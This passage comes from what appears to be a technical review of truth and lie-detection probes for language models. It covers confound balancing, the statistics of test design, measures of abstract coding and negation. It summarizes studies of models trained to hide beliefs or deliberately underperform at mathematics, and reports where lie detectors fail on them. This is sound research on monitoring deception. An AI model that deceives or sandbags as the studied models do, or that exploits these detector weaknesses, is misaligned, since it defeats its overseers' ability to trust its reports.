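For lies, the corresponding grid crosses belief, reply and task. Its cells are the four combinations of Canberra or Sydney with "yes" or "no", and the four equivalent combinations for a question from another task.

### Other variables to balance

Crossing six more two-valued variables with the grid would give 512 conditions. It is more practical to balance them by letting each one vary but keeping its distribution the same in both classes.

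| Variable | What a probe might detect instead of the target | How to balance it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Words that are more common in one class | Use the same words equally often in both |
| Length | Longer replies, if lies need more explanation | Match lengths within each task |
| Topic | Topics with more lies or falsehoods | Keep the share of each class equal across topics |
| Instruction | An instruction to lie, or a breach of instructions | Pair every instruction with replies of both classes |
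| User expectation | Agreement with the user | Let the user expect the true answer half the time |
| Authorship | Text the model would not have written | Put the model's own text and supplied text in both classes |

Holding a variable constant does not balance it. A probe trained only on cities finds $g+s$, even though the topic never varied and so could not correlate with the label. The post on exclusive-ors raises the same concern about any feature that is constant in the training data.

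A prompt's topic can be much easier to detect than the behavior a probe is meant to find. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested whether probes could predict misbehavior before a model acted. A Llama model's activations predicted the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best probe for future behavior reached 0.801. Training on one domain and testing on another produced no positive transfer in five of the six combinations.

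User expectation needs care because agreeing with a user and telling the truth often coincide. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates them with multiple-choice questions. It keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer in all ten neutral runs, then adds a hint that makes the model change its answer. The reply may not mention the answer key, so that the transcript alone does not give the label away. (In other settings the user expects a falsehood, and a false reply deceives nobody.)

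### Personas and instructions

The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues shows how much an unbalanced instruction can matter. They asked three models about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once with an ordinary assistant prompt and once with one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. After human review they had 8,916 replies, which they used to test eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions.

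Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when each reply followed the prompt that had produced it. But every false reply followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the same persona prompt and, as a further check, placed both after the assistant prompt.

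They also built tests that reverse particular correlations. In the compliance test, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to "What is 7+6?" appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. The table gives AUROC for five of the earlier probes and one new probe.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Both under persona | Both under assistant | Compliance test |
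|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and translation statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

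All but one of the earlier probes ranked answers in the wrong order on the compliance test. The exception had a reversed sign on most of the other tests too.

Under the assistant prompt, the true reply is also the compliant and the more likely one. Under the persona prompt, it is neither. The two columns therefore form a small grid of truth by prompt, and the AUROC formula gives a rough idea of what the "Did you lie?" probe detects. Its scores of 0.991 and 0.328 correspond to separations of about 3.3 and −0.6. Half their sum, 1.4, is the part that follows truth, and half their difference, 2.0, is the part that reverses with the prompt. For the new probe the two parts are about 2.8 and almost zero. (These figures treat averages over 15 personas as if they were single tests.)

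The new probe uses the same kind of city and translation statements as the first probe in the table, but adds a system prompt that tells the model, for example, always to answer "No" when the correct answer is "Yes". The training data include both answers, labeled by whether they are correct, so in part of the data, giving the correct answer means disobeying the prompt. The perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, and the persona results are better evidence. They also warn that other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of their confound tests but 0.171 with both replies under the persona prompt.

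These scores depend on the choice of target. Von Klinski and colleagues call a reply a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if it fits the persona. A probe that tracked the persona's beliefs would fail their test, but it might correctly identify what the model currently treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that adopting a persona shifts a model's internal representation of truth only part of the way toward the persona's beliefs. The model's belief then falls somewhere between $+1$ and $-1$, and it is unclear whether the reply is a lie.

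### Text the model did not write

Researchers often train probes on text they supply, because models rarely produce the falsehoods needed for training. If researchers supply all the false text and the model writes all the true text, a probe can separate the two classes by how surprising the text is to the model. In the persona data, the true reply had a higher likelihood than the false one in 83% of pairs when each reply was scored under its original prompt.

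Supplied text does not necessarily harm a detector. When both the true and the false replies were placed under the assistant prompt, the ten probes had an average AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.778 on the original data, even though the model would not have written the false replies under that prompt. Under the persona prompt, where the model would not have written the true replies, the average was 0.676. The effect seems to depend on whether the true or the false replies are the ones the model would not have written.

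*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a case where authorship matters little. Its probes detect claims that a source document doesn't support, using one model's activations as it reads text written by other models. Leaving one of the writing models out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02. Who wrote a claim doesn't affect whether a document supports it, but it does affect whether the claim is a lie, because a model that only reads a falsehood has not asserted it.

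### Checking that a liar holds the belief it denies

Calling a statement a lie requires evidence about what the model believes, and the usual evidence is what it says in a neutral setting. But a prompt may change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they gave it an implausible role, such as a secret agent under the White House, it almost always dropped the role when asked to stop role-playing. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen.

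Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty, because a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may have learned to produce it automatically without any belief about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or conceal, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

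They then trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen. Some acted on a hidden belief about the user's gender and denied having one, and others deliberately underperformed at mathematics in English. The researchers kept a reply only if the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They tested some of the models on tasks unlike the training data, such as translating a sentence into French, where the form of a verb can depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of these cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

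Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

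The first probe still ranked many lies correctly, but its threshold was almost useless. To test whether fine-tuning was the cause, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret in a prompt to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The first probe again had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the secret came from fine-tuning or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

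A language model that read the reasoning as well as the reply did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Its advantage comes partly from how the lies were selected, because the researchers kept only those whose reasoning revealed the lying model's belief. Cooney and colleagues describe this as circular, since proving that a model believes something is already a form of lie detection, and a test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose.

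Wrong labels also lower the scores of good detectors. In one existing dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous-science question correctly under harmless wording and wrongly under pressure. An automated checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the replies labeled as lies. If all the disputed replies were honest and the remaining labels were right, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.83.

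### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a probe has a mean AUROC of 0.85 on eight held-out tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the mean over all such tasks is

$$0.85 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{8}},$$

or about 0.77 to 0.93. The factor 2.36 comes from the $t$ distribution with seven degrees of freedom. Someone who wants to use the probe on one new task needs a wider interval, because that task will differ from the mean:

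$$0.85 \pm 2.36 \times 0.10 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{8}}.$$

The lower limit is now 0.60. The upper limit is 1.10, which is impossible for an AUROC, so the normal approximation is rough here.

More examples per task would hardly help. With 100 true and 100 false statements, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. Removing that error would only reduce the standard deviation between tasks from 0.10 to about 0.096.

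For example, von Klinski and colleagues' new probe had a mean AUROC of 0.90 over the 15 personas on Gemma 3 27B, with both replies under the persona prompt. The standard deviation was 0.08. The interval for the mean is 0.86 to 0.94, but the lower limit for a new persona is 0.72. One of the 15 personas, the wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, fell below that limit at 0.69.

Counting passes and failures gives a similar picture. If a detector fails on a share $p$ of tasks, it passes ten in a row with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.26, so ten passes out of ten still allow a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Bringing the limit below 10% takes 29 passes without a failure, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. (The same bound applies to the ten identical answers that *Telling FIBS* requires as evidence of a belief. A model that gives another answer a quarter of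 the time would occasionally pass.)

All these calculations assume that the tested tasks and the future task are independent draws from the same population. The personas fit this assumption poorly, since the five fictional ones averaged 0.85 on Gemma 3 and the other ten averaged 0.92. The limit for a new persona therefore depends on which kind it is. Tasks that share a template or an author are also not independent. Eight datasets built from two templates may provide little more information than two tasks, and with two tasks and the same standard deviation, the interval for the mean would cover every possible AUROC.

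## Measuring whether a variable is represented abstractly

Three measures from neuroscience describe how activity is arranged across conditions. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions it was not trained on. The parallelism score is the average cosine between coding directions taken from different pairs of conditions. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear classifier across all possible ways to split the conditions into two groups. Bernardi and colleagues applied all three to an experiment with eight conditions, the same number as in the grid of truth, negation and task.

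### Every way to divide eight conditions

A *dichotomy* divides the conditions into two groups of equal size, and so defines a binary variable. There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight. A group and its complement give the same dichotomy, which leaves 35. In the grid, three of these are the familiar variables: true against false, plain against negated, and cities against translations. Four more are exclusive-ors of these variables, such as truth combined with task. The other 28 have no simple description.

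Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each of the 35 dichotomies, using examples from all eight conditions and testing on new examples from the same eight. Randomly placed points in a high-dimensional space score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence that any classifier transfers to new conditions. When linear classifiers can separate almost any grouping of the conditions, their success at separating true from false is weak evidence of a truth code.

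CCGP has to be computed separately for each dichotomy. For true against false, the steps are:

1. Hold out one of the four true conditions and one of the four false ones. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do this.
2. Train a linear classifier on the remaining six conditions.
3. Measure its accuracy on the two held-out conditions, using equally many examples of each, so that chance is 0.5.
4. Repeat for all 16 choices and average.

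The parallelism score requires no classifier, only the mean activation of each condition:

1. Match every true condition with a different false one. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this.
2. Within each matched pair, subtract the false mean from the true mean and scale the result to length 1. This gives four coding directions.
3. Four directions form six pairs. Compute the cosine for each pair and average the six.
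4. Repeat for all 24 matchings and keep the highest average.

Taking the maximum lets researchers look for parallel structure without deciding in advance which conditions to match. But the number of matchings grows quickly with the number of conditions. Sixteen conditions give 6,435 dichotomies with 40,320 matchings each, so it is more practical to test only the variables of interest.

Random error in the means makes parallel directions look less parallel, just as it does for the angle between two trained probes. Splitting the data gives a simple correction. Take the earlier example with a true cosine of 0.6 and 600 true and 600 false statements per task, and divide each task's statements into two halves. Directions from the two halves of one task have a cosine of about 0.27, and directions from halves of different tasks about 0.16. Dividing the second figure by the first recovers the 0.6.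 (The covariance-weighted cosine is another way to reduce the effect of noisy directions.)

### Two kinds of chance

A score means little unless we know what it would be if the data had no abstract structure. Bernardi and colleagues used two null models, which remove different things from the data.

The first null model gives each trial a random condition label, separately for every neuron. This destroys the relation between activity and conditions but keeps each neuron's range of firing rates. A score above this null shows that the activity carries some information about the conditions. Any variable that can be read from the activity will pass, even if its conditions sit at random places.

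The second null model keeps the conditions distinguishable but moves the center of each one to a random location. It then rescales the centers to preserve their total variance and reassigns the noise among the neurons differently for each condition. A variable can still be perfectly readable under this null model, so a score above it rules out an arbitrary arrangement of separable conditions, the alternative that matters for transfer.

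The random-geometry model is also a stricter test of CCGP than shuffling the data. When the conditions lie far apart, a held-out condition can fall well to the correct side of the boundary by luck. This rarely happens with shuffled data because all the condition means nearly coincide.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapt both ideas to language models. For ordinary decoding, they shuffle the class labels. For CCGP and parallelism, they reorder the entries of the activations differently for each condition. This keeps the spread of values within a condition but breaks any direction the conditions share.

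In a language model, the dimension of the random geometry matters. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.01 in 8,192 dimensions, but 0.1 in 100. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 dimensions, so placing random points evenly in the full space would make chance alignments look far rarer than they are. The random points should therefore vary along the same directions as the real ones. They must also go through the same maximization over matchings, because the best of 24 averages tends to be above zero even for random points.

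### A worked example

Suppose the task offset $b$ and the shared part $g$ each have length 2, the task-specific part $s$ has length 1, all three are at right angles to each other, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. The four conditions are true and false statements about cities and about translations.

A classifier trained on all four conditions uses the direction $g$. The true and false means lie 2 units on either side of its threshold, so its accuracy is $\Phi(2)=0.98$.

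Four conditions allow only two ways to match true statements with false ones. Pairing each true statement with the false one on the same topic gives coding directions along $g+s$ and $g-s$, whose cosine is again 0.6. Pairing it with the false one on the other topic gives $g+b$ and $g-b$, whose cosine is 0. The parallelism score is the higher of the two cosines, 0.6.

For transfer between tasks, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula that uses this cosine directly. If $\delta$ is the new task's coding direction at full length and $\sigma$ the noise along the probe, then

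$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{2\sigma}\cdot\cos\theta\right).$$

Here $|\delta|=2\sqrt5$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(2.24\times0.6)=0.91$. The formula assumes the threshold is at the midpoint of the new task, which is true in this example because $b$ is perpendicular to the probe.

CCGP as defined above is only 0.71, averaged over the four ways to choose one true and one false condition for training. Two of these choices use a single topic, and each gives 0.91. The other two train on true cities against false translations, or on true translations against false cities. Topic and truth coincide in this training data, so the classifier learns $g+b$ or $g-b$. It is tested on the remaining two conditions, where topic and truth are paired the opposite way. Since $b$ and $g$ are equally long, their contributions cancel and the accuracy is 0.50.

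The 0.91 is the relevant figure for someone using a detector, because nobody would deliberately train a truth probe on true statements about one topic and false statements about another. The other figure is a more general measure of whether truth dominates the arrangement enough to be recovered from any pair of conditions. It depends heavily on how far apart the tasks are, as the table shows for fixed $g$ and $s$.

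| Length of b | Accuracy from one task to the other | Accuracy when topic and truth coincide in training | CCGP over all four training pairs | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the last row, CCGP is at chance even though the probe transfers well between tasks. This case may be common in language models, since the activations that Azizian and colleagues plotted formed separate clusters for most tasks. In the first row, by contrast, the parallelism score of 0.88 overstates the cosine of 0.6 that determines transfer, because the tasks lie so close together that the best matching is one that pairs statements across topics. Someone testing a detector should fix the matching in advance, pairing conditions that differ only in the label.

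The label-by-task dichotomy is the mixed split from the earlier examples. A classifier trained on all four conditions separates its two sides with an accuracy of $\Phi(1)=0.84$, because $s$ has length 1. The dichotomy's parallelism score is −0.6 and its CCGP is 0.09, so it is not abstract at all, even though a classifier can decode it. Averaging the accuracies for label, task and label-by-task gives a shattering dimensionality of 0.93, but we can't tell from this average alone which of the three variables can transfer.

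### Which conditions to hold out

With eight conditions, the usual CCGP has a second drawback for someone using a detector. Just four of its 16 splits hold out two conditions that differ only in truth. Even in those four, the training data include other examples from the same task. For example, if the held-out pair is negated translations, the classifier has already been trained on plain ones.

The table compares three ways to train a difference-of-means probe in the earlier case where the shared part has length 2 and the parts that reverse with negation and with task each have length 1.5.

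| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except negated translations | Negated translations | 0.88 |
| Plain and negated cities | Plain and negated translations | 0.76 |
| Plain cities | Average over the other three kinds | 0.75 |

A new task resembles the second row most closely, so an estimate of 0.88 would be too optimistic. The third row uses a variant from Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. They train on one setting of all the other variables and test on every other setting, which also avoids training pairs in which two variables coincide. The average still hides the failure on negated translations, where accuracy is only 0.43, so a tester should report the individual results too.

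### Monkeys that switch between contexts

Bernardi and colleagues developed their procedures for two monkeys performing a reversal task. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four images. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images, and for the other two only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. Each set of rules is a context, and on the trials the researchers analyzed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied.

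After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. They then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they must have inferred from one or more outcomes that the other rules had changed too.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Context, reward and action together define eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, called dichotomies. Just before the next image appeared, most dichotomies could be decoded in all three areas, but few were abstract. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas. The previous action could also be decoded in all three, but it was abstract only in the two frontal areas.

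The clearest contrast is between how two brain areas represented context. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the image appeared, decoders trained on all conditions read context with an accuracy of about 0.9, and CCGP was about 0.8. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, after the image appeared, decoding was just as accurate but CCGP was at chance. The researchers suggest that the monkeys had to combine context with the image to choose a response, and that this mixing may have disrupted the abstract code, but had too few neurons to check.

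They also compared trials the monkeys got right with trials they got wrong. On error trials, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three brain areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly, and the researchers conclude that performance is related to the geometry of the code.

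Ordinary decoding also fell on errors, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but these estimates were about three times more uncertain than those for CCGP. The data are therefore good evidence that CCGP is lower on errors, but they provide little evidence that ordinary decoding is unaffected.

Most of the neurons were not recorded at the same time, so the researchers combined separate recordings into artificial population responses, which discards most of the noise correlations between neurons. A language model's activations are all available at once, and a tester should keep each activation vector whole because correlated noise can change how well a probe transfers.

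### How training can create an abstract code

Bernardi and colleagues then tested whether an artificial network would develop a similar geometry. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on handwritten digits from 1 to 8. The network had to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The shapes of the digits don't favor these two groupings over the other 33 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four.

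In the second hidden layer, only parity and size had a CCGP and a parallelism score significantly above chance. But a linear classifier could still separate nearly all 35 dichotomies almost perfectly, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.96. Training had made the two required variables abstract without removing information about the others.

However, training on a variable does not always make its code abstract. Alleman and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and varied the geometry of the inputs, the geometry of the required outputs, and the nonlinearity (the function each unit applies to its total input). With Tanh, which levels off at both ends, the hidden layer tended to take on the geometry of the outputs. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the hidden layer kept more of the geometry of the inputs.

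The difference comes from how individual units learn. A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it, so training strengthens its initial selectivity, and different units specialize in different inputs. A Tanh unit learns little from inputs that already produce a strong positive or negative response, so its responses to inputs with the same label become more alike. When the researchers capped ReLU so that it also leveled off at the top, the networks behaved almost exactly like Tanh networks.

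When the required output was an exclusive-or of two input variables, parallelism and CCGP were low with either nonlinearity, even though the networks learned the task. A single layer cannot turn an exclusive-or into an abstract variable. Since a lie is an exclusive-or of belief and reply, the layer that first computes it may not represent it in a form that transfers. Later layers still could, because in the deeper networks the researchers trained, each successive hidden layer resembled the outputs more closely.

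Yang and colleagues derive an exact result for a simpler network without nonlinearities. Let $\nu = |s|^2/|g|^2$, the squared length of the task-specific part relative to the shared part. The cosine between the two coding directions is then $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. If $\nu_x$ is this ratio for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the targets that the network learns to produce, training ends at

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

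If the targets contain no task-specific part, then $\nu_y=0$ and the coding directions become parallel, whatever the inputs look like. If the inputs are placed at random, so that $\nu_x=1$, and the targets have $\nu_y=1/4$, the cosine between the coding directions ends at only 1/3. With ReLU, targets with no task-specific part are not always enough, because in the two-layer model the directions become parallel only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1.

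A classifier trained to output "true" or "false" would have $\nu_y=0$ for truth. A language model is instead trained to predict the next token, and the effect of truth on that token may well depend on the topic and wording. Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ can be substantial in such training. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a truth code will be abstract, although it explains how one could be.

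It also predicts that nonlinearities make coding directions less parallel. To test this, the researchers took Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, and removed the nonlinearity from the last block before the activations they measured. They used 18 concepts that distinguish one language from another, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". The coding directions became more parallel for all 18, but probe accuracy on new words rose by only about one percentage point on average.

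Learning many tasks at once may also produce abstract representations. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that a network must represent the underlying variables abstractly if it classifies optimally on enough different tasks. There are enough tasks when the directions separating their classes span the space of underlying variables. Experiments with recurrent networks and GPT-2 transformers agree with the proof. The proof covers the variables that the tasks depend on, so it would apply to truth only if the training tasks depended on truth in this way.

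### New rules and new stimuli

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, followed the process in two macaques, recording neural activity from the first session of a new task onward. The animals saw a color and then a shape, and were rewarded for blue with a square or green with a diamond, but not for the other two combinations. Neither feature alone predicted reward, so the rule was an exclusive-or.

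At first, color, shape and their combination could all be read from the prefrontal cortex. During learning, color and shape became less readable, the combination stayed as readable as before, and shattering dimensionality fell. A decoder for the combination also transferred better between conditions. The researchers point out that this might only reflect the expectation of a reward.

Their second experiment avoids that problem. They added two new colors, pink and khaki, which played the same roles as blue and green. Context now meant which shape would earn a reward, and the researchers tried to decode it before any shape appeared, when the animals could not yet expect a reward or prepare for one. As learning progressed, a decoder trained on one pair of colors decoded context more accurately from the other pair (one-sided P = 0.023), while ordinary decoding of context did not change significantly.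 By the end, transfer was as accurate as ordinary decoding.

The responses of single neurons changed in the same way. Early on, a neuron's preference between the contexts with the old colors had a correlation of −0.15 with its preference with the new colors, which was not significant. Late in learning the correlation was 0.37. (The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so they compared different samples of neurons rather than following the same cells.)

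*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) reports parallel coding in people. Participants performed 64 tasks built from 12 rules, and most of the rule combinations were new to them. Parallelism averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules in the brain regions where it was significant.

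These scores illustrate that a statistically significant result can still mean poor transfer in practice. If the scores had no measurement error, a cosine of 0.15 would reduce a separation of 4.5 to about 0.7 and accuracy to 63%. Brain scans are noisy, so the real cosines are probably higher.

Ito and colleagues also trained small networks on simple rules before testing them on the full tasks. Parallelism and accuracy on unseen tasks rose together during this training, but both could have risen because the networks were learning the rules. Training on single rules alone significantly raised parallelism, but accuracy on the full tasks was only 32%, with chance at 25%. Higher parallelism was not enough for the networks to combine the rules well.

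### Reversal learning in language models

Zeng and Wang turned the monkeys' reversal task into text. They gave a model a list of completed trials, each showing one of four nonsense words (such as "baf"), the correct response ("left" or "right") and a payment. The model then had to choose the response to the next word. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct responses to all four words reversed without notice. A model that had learned that the responses reverse together could see one word's response change and update its answers to the other three. Otherwise it would have to relearn each word separately.

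The researchers ran 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for 30 sessions each. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the surprising trial. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard, and larger models met it more often.

They then measured the models' activations just before each response. CCGP for context was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference than in sessions without it, and the parallelism score was 0.081 higher. When they compared contexts across pairs of words, CCGP was 0.850 with inference and 0.754 without, and parallelism was 0.495 with inference and 0.407 without. The word's identity was almost perfectly readable in both kinds of session and transferred just as well between contexts. The differences for context were largest in the later layers.

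Model size may explain part of this result. The analysis pools sessions from all 11 models, and larger models showed inference more often and tended to have more abstract context codes. Comparing sessions of the same model would control for size.

An abstract context code was also not sufficient for inference. Before the next word appeared, CCGP for context was close to 0.90 in sessions without inference and about 0.93 in sessions with it. One reason may be that inference is needed only in the first few trials after a switch, while the measurements cover correct trials throughout each block. On most of these trials, the model had already received plenty of evidence about the current rules.

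To look for a causal effect, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models in two ways. In the first, the models learned to predict the responses and payments in sessions with other nonsense words. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, CCGP for context from 0.591 to 0.666, and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. Performance improved and the code became more abstract, but this experiment cannot show which change caused the other.

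The second method trained the geometry directly. It sorted activations into eight conditions by context, correct response and payment. For each variable, it then adjusted the model to make the coding directions from different conditions more parallel. Although the models received no training in predicting the next word, the share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying the method only to early layers raised accuracy by 0.048, which was not significant. The gain was 0.166 for middle layers and 0.206 for late ones.

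This is the strongest evidence in the study that geometry affects behavior, because the training objective included only geometry. However, sorting the activations required the true context and the correct response on every trial. The models may have benefited from this information as well as from parallel directions. Training with the same labels but a different geometric target would help separate these effects.

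### What high scores leave open

A high parallelism score does not guarantee transfer, because it does not account for the noise, the distance between classes or the position of the threshold. A shifted threshold does lower CCGP, but so does a wrong direction. Reporting AUROC alongside CCGP helps tell the two apart.

CCGP can differ little between very different geometries when the classes are far apart. With a separation of 8, a cosine of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.98, so raising the cosine to 0.9 can add at most two percentage points. This may be why Alleman and colleagues sometimes found large differences in parallelism with little difference in CCGP.

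A more basic limit is that the monkeys had practiced all the conditions many times, including those that Bernardi and colleagues held out when training the decoder. The researchers assume that transfer between familiar conditions is a good guide to transfer to unfamiliar ones, provided the unfamiliar ones are not too different.

In the experiment with new colors, context could be decoded about as well while pink and khaki were still new to the animals as it ever could, but a decoder transferred less well between the old and new colors than it did after weeks of practice. A high CCGP among the familiar conditions alone would not have predicted this weaker transfer, which is a reason for caution.

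Language models have probably been trained on many statements about cities and translations, so holding out one of these tasks tests whether a probe works on a task that is new to the probe but familiar to the model. Testing whether it also works on tasks unfamiliar to the model requires material unlike the model's training data.

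## Truth probes, negation and the choice of layer

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves its topic and most of its words unchanged. The simplest way to test whether a truth probe works across conditions is therefore to train it on plain statements and score it on negated ones.

### Worse than chance on negated facts

Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small neural networks that classified statements as true or false from a model's activations. Probes trained on five topics worked fairly well on a sixth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt the probes for the 60-layer LLaMA 30B, and these also transferred between topics, with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.97. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

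| Layer | Plain science facts | Negated facts, trained on plain statements of other topics | Negated facts, after adding plain science facts and 550 negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 0.373 is worse than guessing. Accuracy was similar on negated statements about companies, ranging from 0.43 to 0.56 before the extra training data and from 0.57 to 0.63 after it.

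Levinstein and Herrmann found it surprising that the extra data helped so little, but the proportions may explain much of it. Let $g$ be the part of the truth code that plain and negated statements share, and $s$ the part that reverses with negation. If a share $p$ of the training statements is negated, and each form has equal numbers of true and false statements, a difference-of-means probe points along

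$$g + (1-2p)\,s.$$

The 550 negated statements joined about 16,000 plain ones, so $p$ was about 0.03 and the probe would have kept 93% of $s$. (The actual probes were nonlinear and could have learned a separate rule for negated statements, but so few examples gave them little reason to.)

The paper also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to assign both confident probabilities that add up to 1. The trained probes did this but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

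Suppose plain and negated statements are shifted by $+b$ and $-b$, and true and false ones by $+g$ and $-g$. A statement and its negation then differ by $2b+2g$ when the statement is true and by $2b-2g$ when it is false, so a probe along $b$ separates every pair without using truth. Subtracting the mean of each form should remove $b$, but the nonlinear probes could still distinguish the two forms in two of the three layers tested.

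Levinstein and Herrmann also list properties that coincide with truth on easily labeled data, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Negated training examples rule out the first but not the other two.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the other puts true plain statements on the same side as false negated ones. They found both directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

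The general direction is $g$, and the direction that flips sign for negated statements is $s$. The coding directions are $t_A = 2(g+s)$ for plain statements and $t_N = 2(g-s)$ for negated ones, so their sum is proportional to $g$ and their difference to $s$. Like a measure of word association, $s$ separates "Krasnodar is in Russia" and "Krasnodar is not in Russia" from the corresponding statements about South Africa. Researchers often call $s$ the polarity direction, but $b$ detects negation and $s$ doesn't.

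Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $s$ and leaves $g$, the general direction. Bürger and colleagues built a linear classifier on $g$ and tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model itself produced lies. It classified 93.8% of the replies correctly.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the two parts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small 28-layer model. At layer 14, a direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, $s$ is about 1.6 times as long as $g$.

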